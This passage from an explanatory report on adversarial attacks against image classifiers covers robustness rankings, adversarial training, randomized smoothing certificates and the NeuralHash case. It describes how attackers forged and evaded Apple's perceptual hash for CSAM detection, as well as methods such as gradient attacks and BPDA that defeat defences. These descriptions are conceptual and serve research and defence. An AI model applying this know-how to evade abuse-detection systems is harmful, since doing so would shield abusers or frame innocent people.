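| Fort's own attack, on a stronger network | Not reported | Above 20%, preliminary |

The two sides have not agreed on a figure for the ensemble's robustness. The attackers tested the demonstration code Fort released, while Fort tested a larger ensemble using all 54 layers of a ResNet152. Both sides agree that the first attack exceeded its budget, and both have measured some robustness under a correct attack, though well below the accuracy first claimed.

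An attack can be wrong in the same ways as a test of a defence. Here, comparing each attacked image with the original would have exposed the error. The correction changed the size of the result, but the defence still lost about 80 percent of its apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 and 70 percent on CIFAR-100. The remaining robustness is only an upper bound, and although it exceeds that of an ordinary network, it is far below what adversarially trained networks had already achieved. The attackers did not test the versions with added adversarial training, so the highest claims, 78 and 51 percent, remain untested against this attack.

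Independent experiments also suggest that the design helps but cannot replace adversarial training. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a master's thesis, used Fort's code and found that the vote among layers nearly always did better than the final layer alone. But PGD could bring accuracy close to zero unless the training combined noise, shuffled resolutions and attacked pictures. With all three, attacks reduced accuracy only slightly. Jabary had hoped that the design would make adversarial training unnecessary, but concluded that it did not. Attacks aimed at the ensemble as a whole were generally ineffective, which could mean that the ensemble was robust or that its gradients were misleading.

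### Changes that also affect people

Fort also concludes that some of the successful attacks that stayed within the limit seemed to change what people saw. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network did.

If people agree with the network, the picture is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and counting it as a failure makes the defence look worse than it is. This objection applies to the 8/255 budget, because using it means assuming that such small changes never alter what a person sees. The objection may matter more for CIFAR pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes hard to recognise even without an attack.

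Two chosen pictures and a short list of answers cannot show how often this happens. Fort says only that it happened "not infrequently". A better test would mix many attacked pictures with untouched and randomly altered ones and let people choose from all 100 classes. The share of attacked pictures that changed people's answers could then be subtracted from the network's failure rate.

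## Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, the defences that have held so far

Under the corrected attack, the multi-resolution ensemble kept 11 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained networks keep more than 70 percent at the same budget, and stronger attacks have barely lowered such figures. Adversarial training works by attacking the network while it learns. Randomized smoothing, the other defence that has held, takes a vote over noisy copies of the picture. It comes with a proof of how much an attacker must alter the picture before the result can change.

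### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training picture, y for its correct label and E for the average over the training set. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The designer then chooses parameters that keep even this worst loss low, which is the outer minimum. Ordinary training has only the outer minimum, with δ fixed at zero.

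In practice, training repeats three steps.

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and attack each one with PGD, using the network's current parameters.
2. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping the original labels.
3. Attack the next batch afresh, because the old attacks lose their effect as the network changes.

To see what this does to a classifier, suppose cats and dogs differ in one strong pixel and 100 weak ones, with values measured from mid-grey. The strong pixel is +0.5 for 90 percent of cats and −0.5 for the rest, with the signs reversed for dogs. Each weak pixel averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with independent random variation of 0.05. The attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

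| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak pixels | 99.997% | 2.3% |
| The strong pixel | 90% | 90% |

Averaging 100 weak pixels cancels most of their random variation, so ordinary training relies on them. But an attacker can shift them all in the wrong direction at once, which moves the average for a typical cat image from +0.02 to −0.01. Adversarial training therefore favours the strong pixel, which lowers clean accuracy by nearly ten points. This example is adapted from one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues.

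Adversarial training has no hidden step or random choice for an attacker to work around, and its gradients remain usable. But it doesn't guarantee robustness. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the network may learn to make the training attack fail without becoming robust. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of methods for testing robustness, cites a 2025 finding that even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

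### Ranking the defences

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the main public ranking of robust classifiers. They observed that more than 3,000 papers had left it unclear which defences work. To make one standard test reasonably reliable, they admit only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation while classifying. Most of the cleaning steps and purifiers described earlier would break at least one of these rules.

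The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on only the pictures where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth changes random squares in the picture and uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not hinder it. According to Talluri, when its designers first ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defences, accuracy was lower than in earlier tests for all but one, often by more than ten points.

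These were the best results in four of the rankings in May 2026. An ordinary network scores zero in the two CIFAR-10 rankings and on ImageNet.

| Pictures and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

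Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best listed network from 2019 has 59.53 percent robust accuracy, and the best from 2020 has 65.87. The record rose to 71.07 percent in 2023 and 73.71 in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 network first in June 2026.

That network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures as well as CIFAR-10's own 50,000. Salvatore and colleagues point to a theoretical reason why extra data helps. In a simple model, robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, and the number needed grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. They also note that the leading methods get their extra pictures from diffusion models, which gave limited protection when used as purifiers.

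Several checks suggest that these figures are close to the truth for the stated budgets. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran a long chain of further attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which lowered the measured accuracy of three of them by only 0.07 to 0.16 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* weakened AutoAttack by dropping one of its four attacks and cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40, and accuracy rose by only about half a point. Many of the defences in earlier sections lost tens of points when somebody improved the attack.

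AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a new kind of defence. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations of its internal features around their average. Under AutoAttack it seemed to set a record in all four rankings, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, still lists it first in each. But RobustBench also records the strongest known attack on each network. For MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, that is a version of PGD with BPDA, which replaces a blocked gradient with a smooth substitute.

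| Pictures and norm | Network without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In every ranking, the apparent gain from the added step became a small loss when the attacker took that step into account. The underlying adversarial training still provided protection.

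### From a noise test to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing starts from the same calculation as the noise test by Ford and colleagues. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of the picture, classify each copy and return the most common label. If f gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change shorter than

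R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in the L2 norm can alter the result of the vote. R is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16.

The noise test estimated the distance to the nearest error as −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate in noise. An error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.5 again gives 1.16, because −Φ⁻¹(0.01) equals Φ⁻¹(0.99). But this estimate was for the original classifier and was reliable only if the boundary was roughly flat, whereas the certificate applies to the vote and requires no assumption about the boundary.

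The proof is based on the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that label 99 percent of the noisy copies "cat", the one that loses this majority fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture by r, this classifier's share of "cat" labels falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and every other classifier in this group keeps at least that share.

| Length of the attacker's change | Smallest possible share of "cat" labels |
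|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 90.8% |
| 1.00 | 62.8% |
| 1.16 | 50.0% |
| 1.50 | 25.0% |

The noise test assumed a flat boundary for convenience. In randomized smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a lower limit. The vote also protects against thin spikes of errors, which a noise test misses. Even if an attacker finds a spike, it has little effect on the vote because only a few of the noisy copies land in it.

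This answers the objection for changes within the radius. An attacker who knows f, σ and the proof still cannot change the majority, because the proof covers every change up to that length. An observation about harmless noise did lead to a defence, but only after Cohen and colleagues changed the classifier and proved a worst-case result. The network in *PRBench*, which was trained on noise but without the majority vote, had zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

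The defender cannot check every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The next table shows the largest radius they can obtain at σ = 0.5 with 99.9 percent confidence, when every sampled copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies classified | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
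| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but noise with σ = 0.5 changes a typical value by about 128 of the 255 brightness steps. The classifier has to recognise objects through this noise, which limits accuracy even without an attacker.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, a team including Carlini, Tramèr and Kolter raised this to 71 percent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. This resembles DiffPure, but the guarantee holds even if the diffusion model restores pictures badly, because p then falls and the certified radius shrinks.

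The same reasoning explains why DiffPure has so little guaranteed protection. It also starts by adding Gaussian noise, so a majority vote over its results has a certificate. But with DiffPure's usual noise level and 99 percent agreement, the certificate would cover only changes of less than two brightness steps per value, while attackers on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed eight.

Certified radii look even smaller when converted to L-infinity budgets. Changing each of an image's n values by the same amount gives an L2 length of √n times that amount. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers about 5.4 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.76 on ImageNet. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, σ would have to be 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white.

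Other methods calculate guarantees directly from a network's parameters, and bugs in the software can undermine those guarantees. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test for neural network verifiers that revealed bugs in three established ones.

### What robustness costs

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust network's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks in four of the RobustBench rankings.

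| Pictures and norm | Average clean accuracy | Points below a similar ordinary network | Points below the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.49% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 66.61% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 73.12% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The comparison with similar networks better shows how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks may also be larger or have more training data. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had to use the closest design with a published accuracy. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, and the other gaps change little or not at all. The accuracies come from separate publications, so some of the difference may be due to other differences in training.

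Robust networks have become more accurate on clean pictures. Robust ImageNet networks from 2020 averaged 60.25 percent clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35 percent. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19 percent clean accuracy and 69.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even a small gap in clean accuracy can matter in practice. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3 percent of clean pictures, while the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies 0.5 percent, about a twelfth as many.

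Adversarially trained networks can also be worse than ordinary ones at handling natural changes. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest artificial fog. An ordinary network was 74.4 percent accurate, while three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet's corrupted pictures, an adversarially trained network in the ranking scored 36.09 percent, compared with 39.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The link between natural and adversarial errors is therefore unreliable in this direction too.

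Both defences need much more computation than an undefended network. Adversarial training with k steps of PGD takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. The trained network then runs at normal speed. Randomized smoothing uses ordinary training on noisy pictures, but it has to run the network thousands of times for each picture it certifies.

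### Changes outside the budget

A network trained against one kind of change may have little protection against others. In tests by Nie and colleagues, slightly bending the pictures almost completely defeated a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks. Talluri describes a wider comparison of 16 networks, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was worse than random guessing.

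Attacks on a few pixels are another way around an L-infinity budget, because they can change each chosen pixel by up to 255 brightness steps instead of eight. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests such attacks on networks trained for L-infinity robustness, including a new one that uses gradients to find possible changes and the loss to decide which to keep. On ImageNet, the new attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 13.9 points more than Sparse-RS, an earlier attack. Estimates of robustness to few-pixel attacks are evidently less settled than the L-infinity estimates, which years of new attacks have changed by fractions of a point.

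How an attacker distributes changes across an image can also matter. An L1 budget limits the total size of the changes, so an attacker can make a few large ones or many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the size of each change but kept the total budget the same. On ordinary networks, attacks usually kept about 97 percent of their success with caps of at most 32/255. Adversarially trained networks varied more in their response, so for them a test with one form of attack is a less reliable guide to the others.

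Certificates have the same limit. A harmless-looking one-pixel sideways shift has an L2 length of 9.8 if a sharp black-white edge runs the full height of a 32-pixel-high colour image. That is far beyond a certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate does not cover the abrupt change that a small, benign camera movement can cause.

### Measuring how much a network calls "cat"

If adversarial training works by removing a common cause of errors, researchers should be able to identify what it changes. Salvatore and colleagues propose that it shrinks the range of pictures a network confidently assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all inputs that the network classifies as a cat with probability above 0.9. Most of these inputs look nothing like cats.

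To sample the set, they start from a picture of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They repeat this from many starting pictures and measure the dimension of the results in two ways. The first is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If they vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 100, 1 and 1, it is only 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. For sets of high dimension, this gives only a lower limit.

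| CIFAR-10 pictures | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Class of an ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Class of the most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

The paper's main comparison, 3,060 dimensions with 20, combines the two measures, but the gap is very large on either measure. The result also holds for CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Its sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters had about the same dimension.

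Salvatore and colleagues use a simple geometric model to explain why this would make attacks easy. Suppose a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. A random picture can differ from it in the other D − d directions, and each adds one sixth to the squared distance on average. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, this part of the squared distance is about 509 if the class has 20 dimensions and 2 if it has 3,060. The rest depends on the ellipsoid's size.

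Across 18 networks, lower dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy, which fits the model. For the most robust of these networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest dimension were recognisable animals, while samples from other classes looked like noise.

The correlation has several possible explanations. No network was trained specifically to lower the dimension, and networks with higher robust accuracy also differed in size, training data and other respects. A high dimension does not prevent considerable robustness, since one network had 43.21 percent robust accuracy even though the participation ratio of its "frog" class was 3,016, nearly that of an ordinary network.

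The sampling method may also produce part of the pattern. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. In a network that is easy to fool, the search reaches 90 percent confidence after a tiny change, so the samples keep almost the same dimension as the starting noise. In a robust network, the search has to move much farther, which gives the samples more chance to become alike. The low dimension could then be a result of robustness. Salvatore and colleagues could reply that an ordinary network really labels all that noise "cat", so its class does spread in nearly every direction, but this would not show which property causes the other.

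The fixed threshold of 0.9 raises a similar problem. Ordinary networks often give test photographs a probability of 95 percent or more, while robust ones typically give 60 to 70 percent. So for a robust network, the samples are far more extreme than typical photographs.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training otherwise identical networks with and without a penalty to lower the dimension, using no attacked pictures, and then testing each with attacks designed for it. Dimension would be a cause if the penalty raised robust accuracy without masking gradients, and at most a by-product if researchers could lower it without any gain in robustness. An easier test would compare classes within one network. In the network with 43.21 percent robust accuracy, the participation ratio was 3,016 for "frog" but 1,397 for "dog", so attackers should find it easier to get other pictures classified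 as frogs than as dogs.

### Robust networks and human categories

Recognisable samples suggest that robust networks classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on pictures designed to make pairs of robust networks disagree. The four ImageNet networks were adversarially trained, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2 to 62.3 percent. For each picture, the researchers chose two networks and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search then adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, until one network assigned high confidence to the first class and the other to the second. The search used only the networks' outputs and tried at most about 11,000 candidates per run.

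Sixty people then each sorted a share of the 1,008 pictures into the two classes, so that every picture received ten judgments. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86 percent of the time. The four networks' labels matched people's choices on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the pictures made with each network, which is no better than chance. Agreement was no higher on pictures that all ten participants had labelled the same way.

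The design of the experiment explains part of this result. The two networks always disagree, so a person's choice must match exactly one of them, and their average agreement with people is always 50 percent. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The pictures were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

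These results do not contradict the robust accuracies in the rankings. Adversarial training controls the label only within a small distance of natural photographs. The generated pictures did not have to stay within that distance, and neither does an attacker who can submit any picture.

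## Apple's NeuralHash: accidental and manufactured matches

In August 2021, Apple announced that it planned to search the photos its US customers store in iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple never launched the system, but it published a detailed estimate of how rarely accidental errors would flag an innocent customer. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had obtained the system's neural network and were deliberately causing errors.

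### A code that survives editing

A perceptual hash is a short code calculated from what a picture looks like. A service can use it to find copies of a known picture even after resizing, which changes nearly every bit of the file. Resized or compressed copies should keep the same code, and different pictures should get different codes. Apple's version, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to turn a picture into 96 bits. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the code stays the same even after someone crops the picture slightly or converts it to black and white.

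Each phone would hold an encrypted list of codes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child-safety organisations. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compare the photo's code with the list, though it could not read the result, and attach an encrypted record containing a small version of the photo. Apple could read the records of matching photos only once an account had enough matches. The method resembles splitting a key into a thousand shares so that any ten restore it but fewer reveal nothing. Apple's staff would then check the small versions and, if they confirmed the matches, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

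### From three false matches to a threshold of thirty

Apple published the figures behind its threshold on 13 August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Apple (2021) had compared 100 million other photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 adult pornographic pictures found none.

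To be cautious, Apple assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the measured rate. It also assumed that every customer had more photos than its largest real customer. It chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

If an account has n photos and each has a chance p of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = np. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least t false matches is very nearly

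P = Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over every k from t upwards.

The table uses Apple's assumed rate of one in a million.

| False matches needed | Account with 100,000 photos | Account with 5.8 million photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 3 in 10¹⁷ | 7.1% |
| 30 | 3 in 10⁶³ | About 1 in a trillion |

Working backwards from Apple's figures, 5.8 million photos is about the largest account for which 30 matches would be enough.

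The small number of false matches in the test is not a serious weakness. If the true rate for such photos were 8 in 100 million, a test of this size would find three or fewer only about 4 percent of the time, and even 8 in 100 million is far below one in a million. It is harder to tell whether the test resembled real use. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* points out that the error rate depends on the number of codes on the list, which Apple had not disclosed, and on the kinds of photos, which outsiders knew almost nothing about.

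The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one false match does not make another more likely. Perceptual hashing makes this doubtful because it gives similar photos the same code. Suppose a customer has 1,000 sets of 30 nearly identical photos, with each set sharing one code. If one photo falsely matches, so do the other 29 in its set, and the account reaches the threshold at once. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false match for each code, this would happen to about one such customer in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the chance would be about 8 in 10⁷⁹. Counting near-copies only once would solve this problem, but other similarities between a customer's photos could still make one false match more likely to accompany another.

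### The first manufactured matches

Apple also published *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), an assessment by David Forsyth, a computer vision researcher at the University of Illinois. He argued that people with illegal pictures could not work out which ones were safe to upload, because the system would give them no feedback. But NeuralHash had to run on customers' phones, so anyone who extracted it could check privately whether an edit had changed a picture's code.

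On 18 August, news broke that someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had found NeuralHash in Apple's existing software and converted it to run on other computers. According to press reports quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), the first claim of a manufactured collision, a pair of different pictures with the same code, came only hours after the network's publication. Ygvar also noticed that, even without an attacker, the same picture could get slightly different codes on different devices, because tiny rounding errors accumulated over more than 200 layers and flipped a few bits.

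A blog post, Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, distinguishes two attacks. In evasion, someone alters an illegal picture so that its code no longer matches the list. In forgery, someone gives a harmless picture a code from the list, to get an innocent person flagged. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, describe 2022 work by Lukas Struppek and colleagues showing that both attacks were possible. Struppek's team forced matches with changes too small to see, and found that slight edits could change a picture's code. They could also guess a picture's category from its code alone, with up to 52 percent success for some categories.

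### Accidental matches in public collections

With the network available, outsiders could also look for natural collisions, which are matches between different pictures that nobody has altered to make them match. Roboflow (2021), a computer vision company, calculated codes for all 1.43 million pictures in its copy of ImageNet. Most of the matches were between copies of the same picture, but two were between different ones. A nail matched a ski, and a hatchet matched a nematode worm. Roboflow's count of about 2 trillion comparisons includes each pair twice, so there were about 1 trillion pairs and the rate was about one collision per 500 billion.

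Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found far more collisions among faces. They used 202,599 celebrity portraits, blurred to varying degrees, and an equally large set of pictures without people.

| Pictures | Natural collisions |
|---|---|
| No people | 0 |
| Faces | 12 |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 |

Twelve collisions among the unblurred portraits is about one per 1.7 billion pairs, or 300 times the ImageNet rate. If all 96 bits were random and independent, the first collision would be expected after about 280 trillion pictures. With faces, it took about 70,000, because many of their bits are far from random. In pictures without people, each bit was 1 between 35 and 65 percent of the time, but for faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside this range. Many bits were also correlated with each other. As a result, faces collided about as often as they would with an ideal 31-bit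 code.

If NCMEC's list had 100,000 codes and customers' photos collided with the listed pictures as often as these portraits collided with each other, each photo would have about a one in 17,000 chance of a false match. That is nearly 60 times the rate Apple assumed. A threshold of 30 matches would still keep the risk of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion for accounts with up to nearly 100,000 photos, if the errors were independent. Independence is least plausible for an album full of the same few faces. But the celebrity portraits are mostly frontal and unusually alike, so real collision rates may be lower, as Apple's test suggests.

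Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that about 5 percent of the pictures in a set of 100 million unblurred faces would share a code with another picture. Their estimate comes from comparing every picture with every other. Apple's one in a trillion is its estimate of the chance that one account would reach 30 matches with a fixed list, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

NeuralHash also missed matches among the portraits. Of at least 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates, about two thirds did not get identical codes. Some of the near-duplicates differed in colour filter or slightly in pose, so this is a harder test than matching resized copies. Accepting codes that differ by a few bits would catch more copies but also produce more false matches.

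### What the other protections relied on

Apple responded to the manufactured collisions by saying that a second hash on its servers would check every match before a person saw it. It had described this check, along with the threshold and human review, on 13 August, before news of the extraction broke.

The threshold is the part of Apple's procedure that depends on how often ordinary pictures match by accident. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls the procedure fairly reasonable without an adversary but says that it "doesn't work at all" with one. An attacker makes a forged picture match deliberately, so the rate of accidental matches doesn't apply to it. The threshold only means that the attacker must get 30 such pictures into the victim's account instead of one.

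Two other protections depend on secrecy. Apple encrypted the list so that attackers would not know which codes to imitate. But once NeuralHash was public, anyone who had a picture they knew to be on the list could calculate its code.

The second hash is easier to keep secret than the first. As Educated Guesswork explains, a service that calculates codes on its own servers can keep its method private, which Apple could not do with a network on every phone. Apple could also replace the second hash without updating any phones, so it is closer to the replaceable key that Kerckhoffs' principle allows. But secrecy is not enough if both hashes collide on the same images. In the extreme case, where the second hash only scrambles the first hash's code, the codes would be different, but every collision in the first hash would also be a collision in the second.

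Roboflow tried CLIP as a stand-in for the second hash and found that it easily distinguished the two images in an early manufactured pair. This is a static test, because the pair was made to fool only NeuralHash. An attacker who knew both networks could search for an image that fooled both, much as Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier and a detector together. An attacker without access to the second network would have to hope that an attack prepared on other networks also worked on it.

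Human review was the strongest protection against a false report to the police, because a reviewer who sees a harmless picture can reject it whatever its code. This protection doesn't depend on the error rate or on a secret. But attackers might produce more false matches than the staff could check.

None of these protections helps against evasion, because a picture whose code no longer matches never reaches the second hash or a reviewer. Educated Guesswork suggests that Apple designed the system assuming nobody would seriously try to evade it, since customers could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos. Keeping NeuralHash secret would have made evasion harder, but it would have undermined Apple's promise that outside researchers could inspect the software.

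### Withdrawal and later measurements

Apple postponed the system and announced in December 2022 that it had cancelled the plan. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel attribute the withdrawal to strong criticism over privacy and security. Even a perfectly accurate hash would not have addressed much of that criticism, such as the fear, reported by MacRumors, that governments would use the system for mass surveillance.

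NeuralHash remained on Apple's devices, and a new version appeared on Macs around the end of 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel again found 12 collisions among unblurred faces and more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured evasion most recently, in *Double Down on Defense*. They tested NeuralHash and seven other hashes with ordinary edits, such as compression, cropping and rotation, and with attacks of three sizes. They then repeated the tests with their own defence, DualShield. The table shows how often a copy of a picture escaped detection by NeuralHash.

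| Change to the picture | NeuralHash alone | With DualShield |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Black-box attack | 35.2% | 4.4% |
| White-box attack | 100.0% | 20.6% |

Without the DualShield defence, NeuralHash scored perfectly on ordinary edits but failed completely against an informed attacker. DualShield greatly reduced the attacks' success, but it also made NeuralHash worse at recognising ordinary copies.

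DualShield has two parts. The first, randomized smoothing, compares noisy copies of the two pictures and decides by vote whether the pictures match. The second slightly alters a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably. Averaged over all eight hashes, smoothing alone cut the success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6 to 43.8 percent, and both parts together cut it to 11.8 percent.

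The vote guarantees a match for changes up to an L2 length of about 0.3. The attacks were allowed changes of up to 40, 90 and 180, so nearly all of the measured resistance is supported only by tests from the defence's designers, not by the proof.

The defence suits a photographer looking for stolen pictures better than it suits Apple's plan. Nobody can add protection to illegal pictures already in circulation, and smoothing needs noisy versions of the listed pictures, which Apple did not have. Sun and colleagues found no cases where DualShield made unrelated pictures match with NeuralHash, but they did not test pictures that an attacker had forced to match.

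## Attackers of vision systems in use, and what adapting costs them

The outsiders who made false matches for NeuralHash attacked a system that Apple never launched. Their work shows what an attacker could do, but the phishers, spammers and pirates who attack systems in daily use want results with little effort or expense and may never calculate a gradient. If most of them rely on blurring, cropping and other simple changes, a defender who understands natural failures may already be prepared for most of the danger. This is a strong reply to the objection. Those who make it accept that an adaptive attacker would often win, but argue that such attackers are rare.

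### What an attacker has to preserve

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. They sorted attackers by what the finished input must still do.

| What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can notice | No compelling case |
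| The same content, even if visibly altered | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An input that looks unsuspicious | A banned person disguises their face to get past cameras and guards |
| Any input with a certain kind of content | A spammer sends an advertisement as a picture |
| No particular content | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises faces |

People who watch a pirated match will tolerate a cropped picture or a thick border. A spammer makes the image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a perturbation budget against.

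Many papers on adversarial examples use the stop sign as their motivating case. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so designers of self-driving cars already have to deal with missing signs. A car that safely handles a sign blown down by wind would handle this attack too.

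In the simplest attack considered, the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the system makes a mistake. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. An attacker would need about 16 clean pictures on average to find an error in the leading robust CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 200 for the best ordinary one.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits. They drew a line across each digit at a random position and angle, leaving the digit readable. It took a median of six tries to make the network err. When they changed only the background, its accuracy fell to zero. Although the defence was built for a sophisticated attacker, it failed against the random lines, a crude attack that required no access to the network.

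Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this analysis, arguing that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. The fast gradient sign method can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but most undefended networks fail on those it does produce. Designers should therefore decide how much accuracy on clean images to give up by estimating how often attackers will be present.

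This estimate leads to a simple break-even point. If a defence costs c points of clean accuracy and gains r points under attack, it raises average accuracy when attacks make up more than

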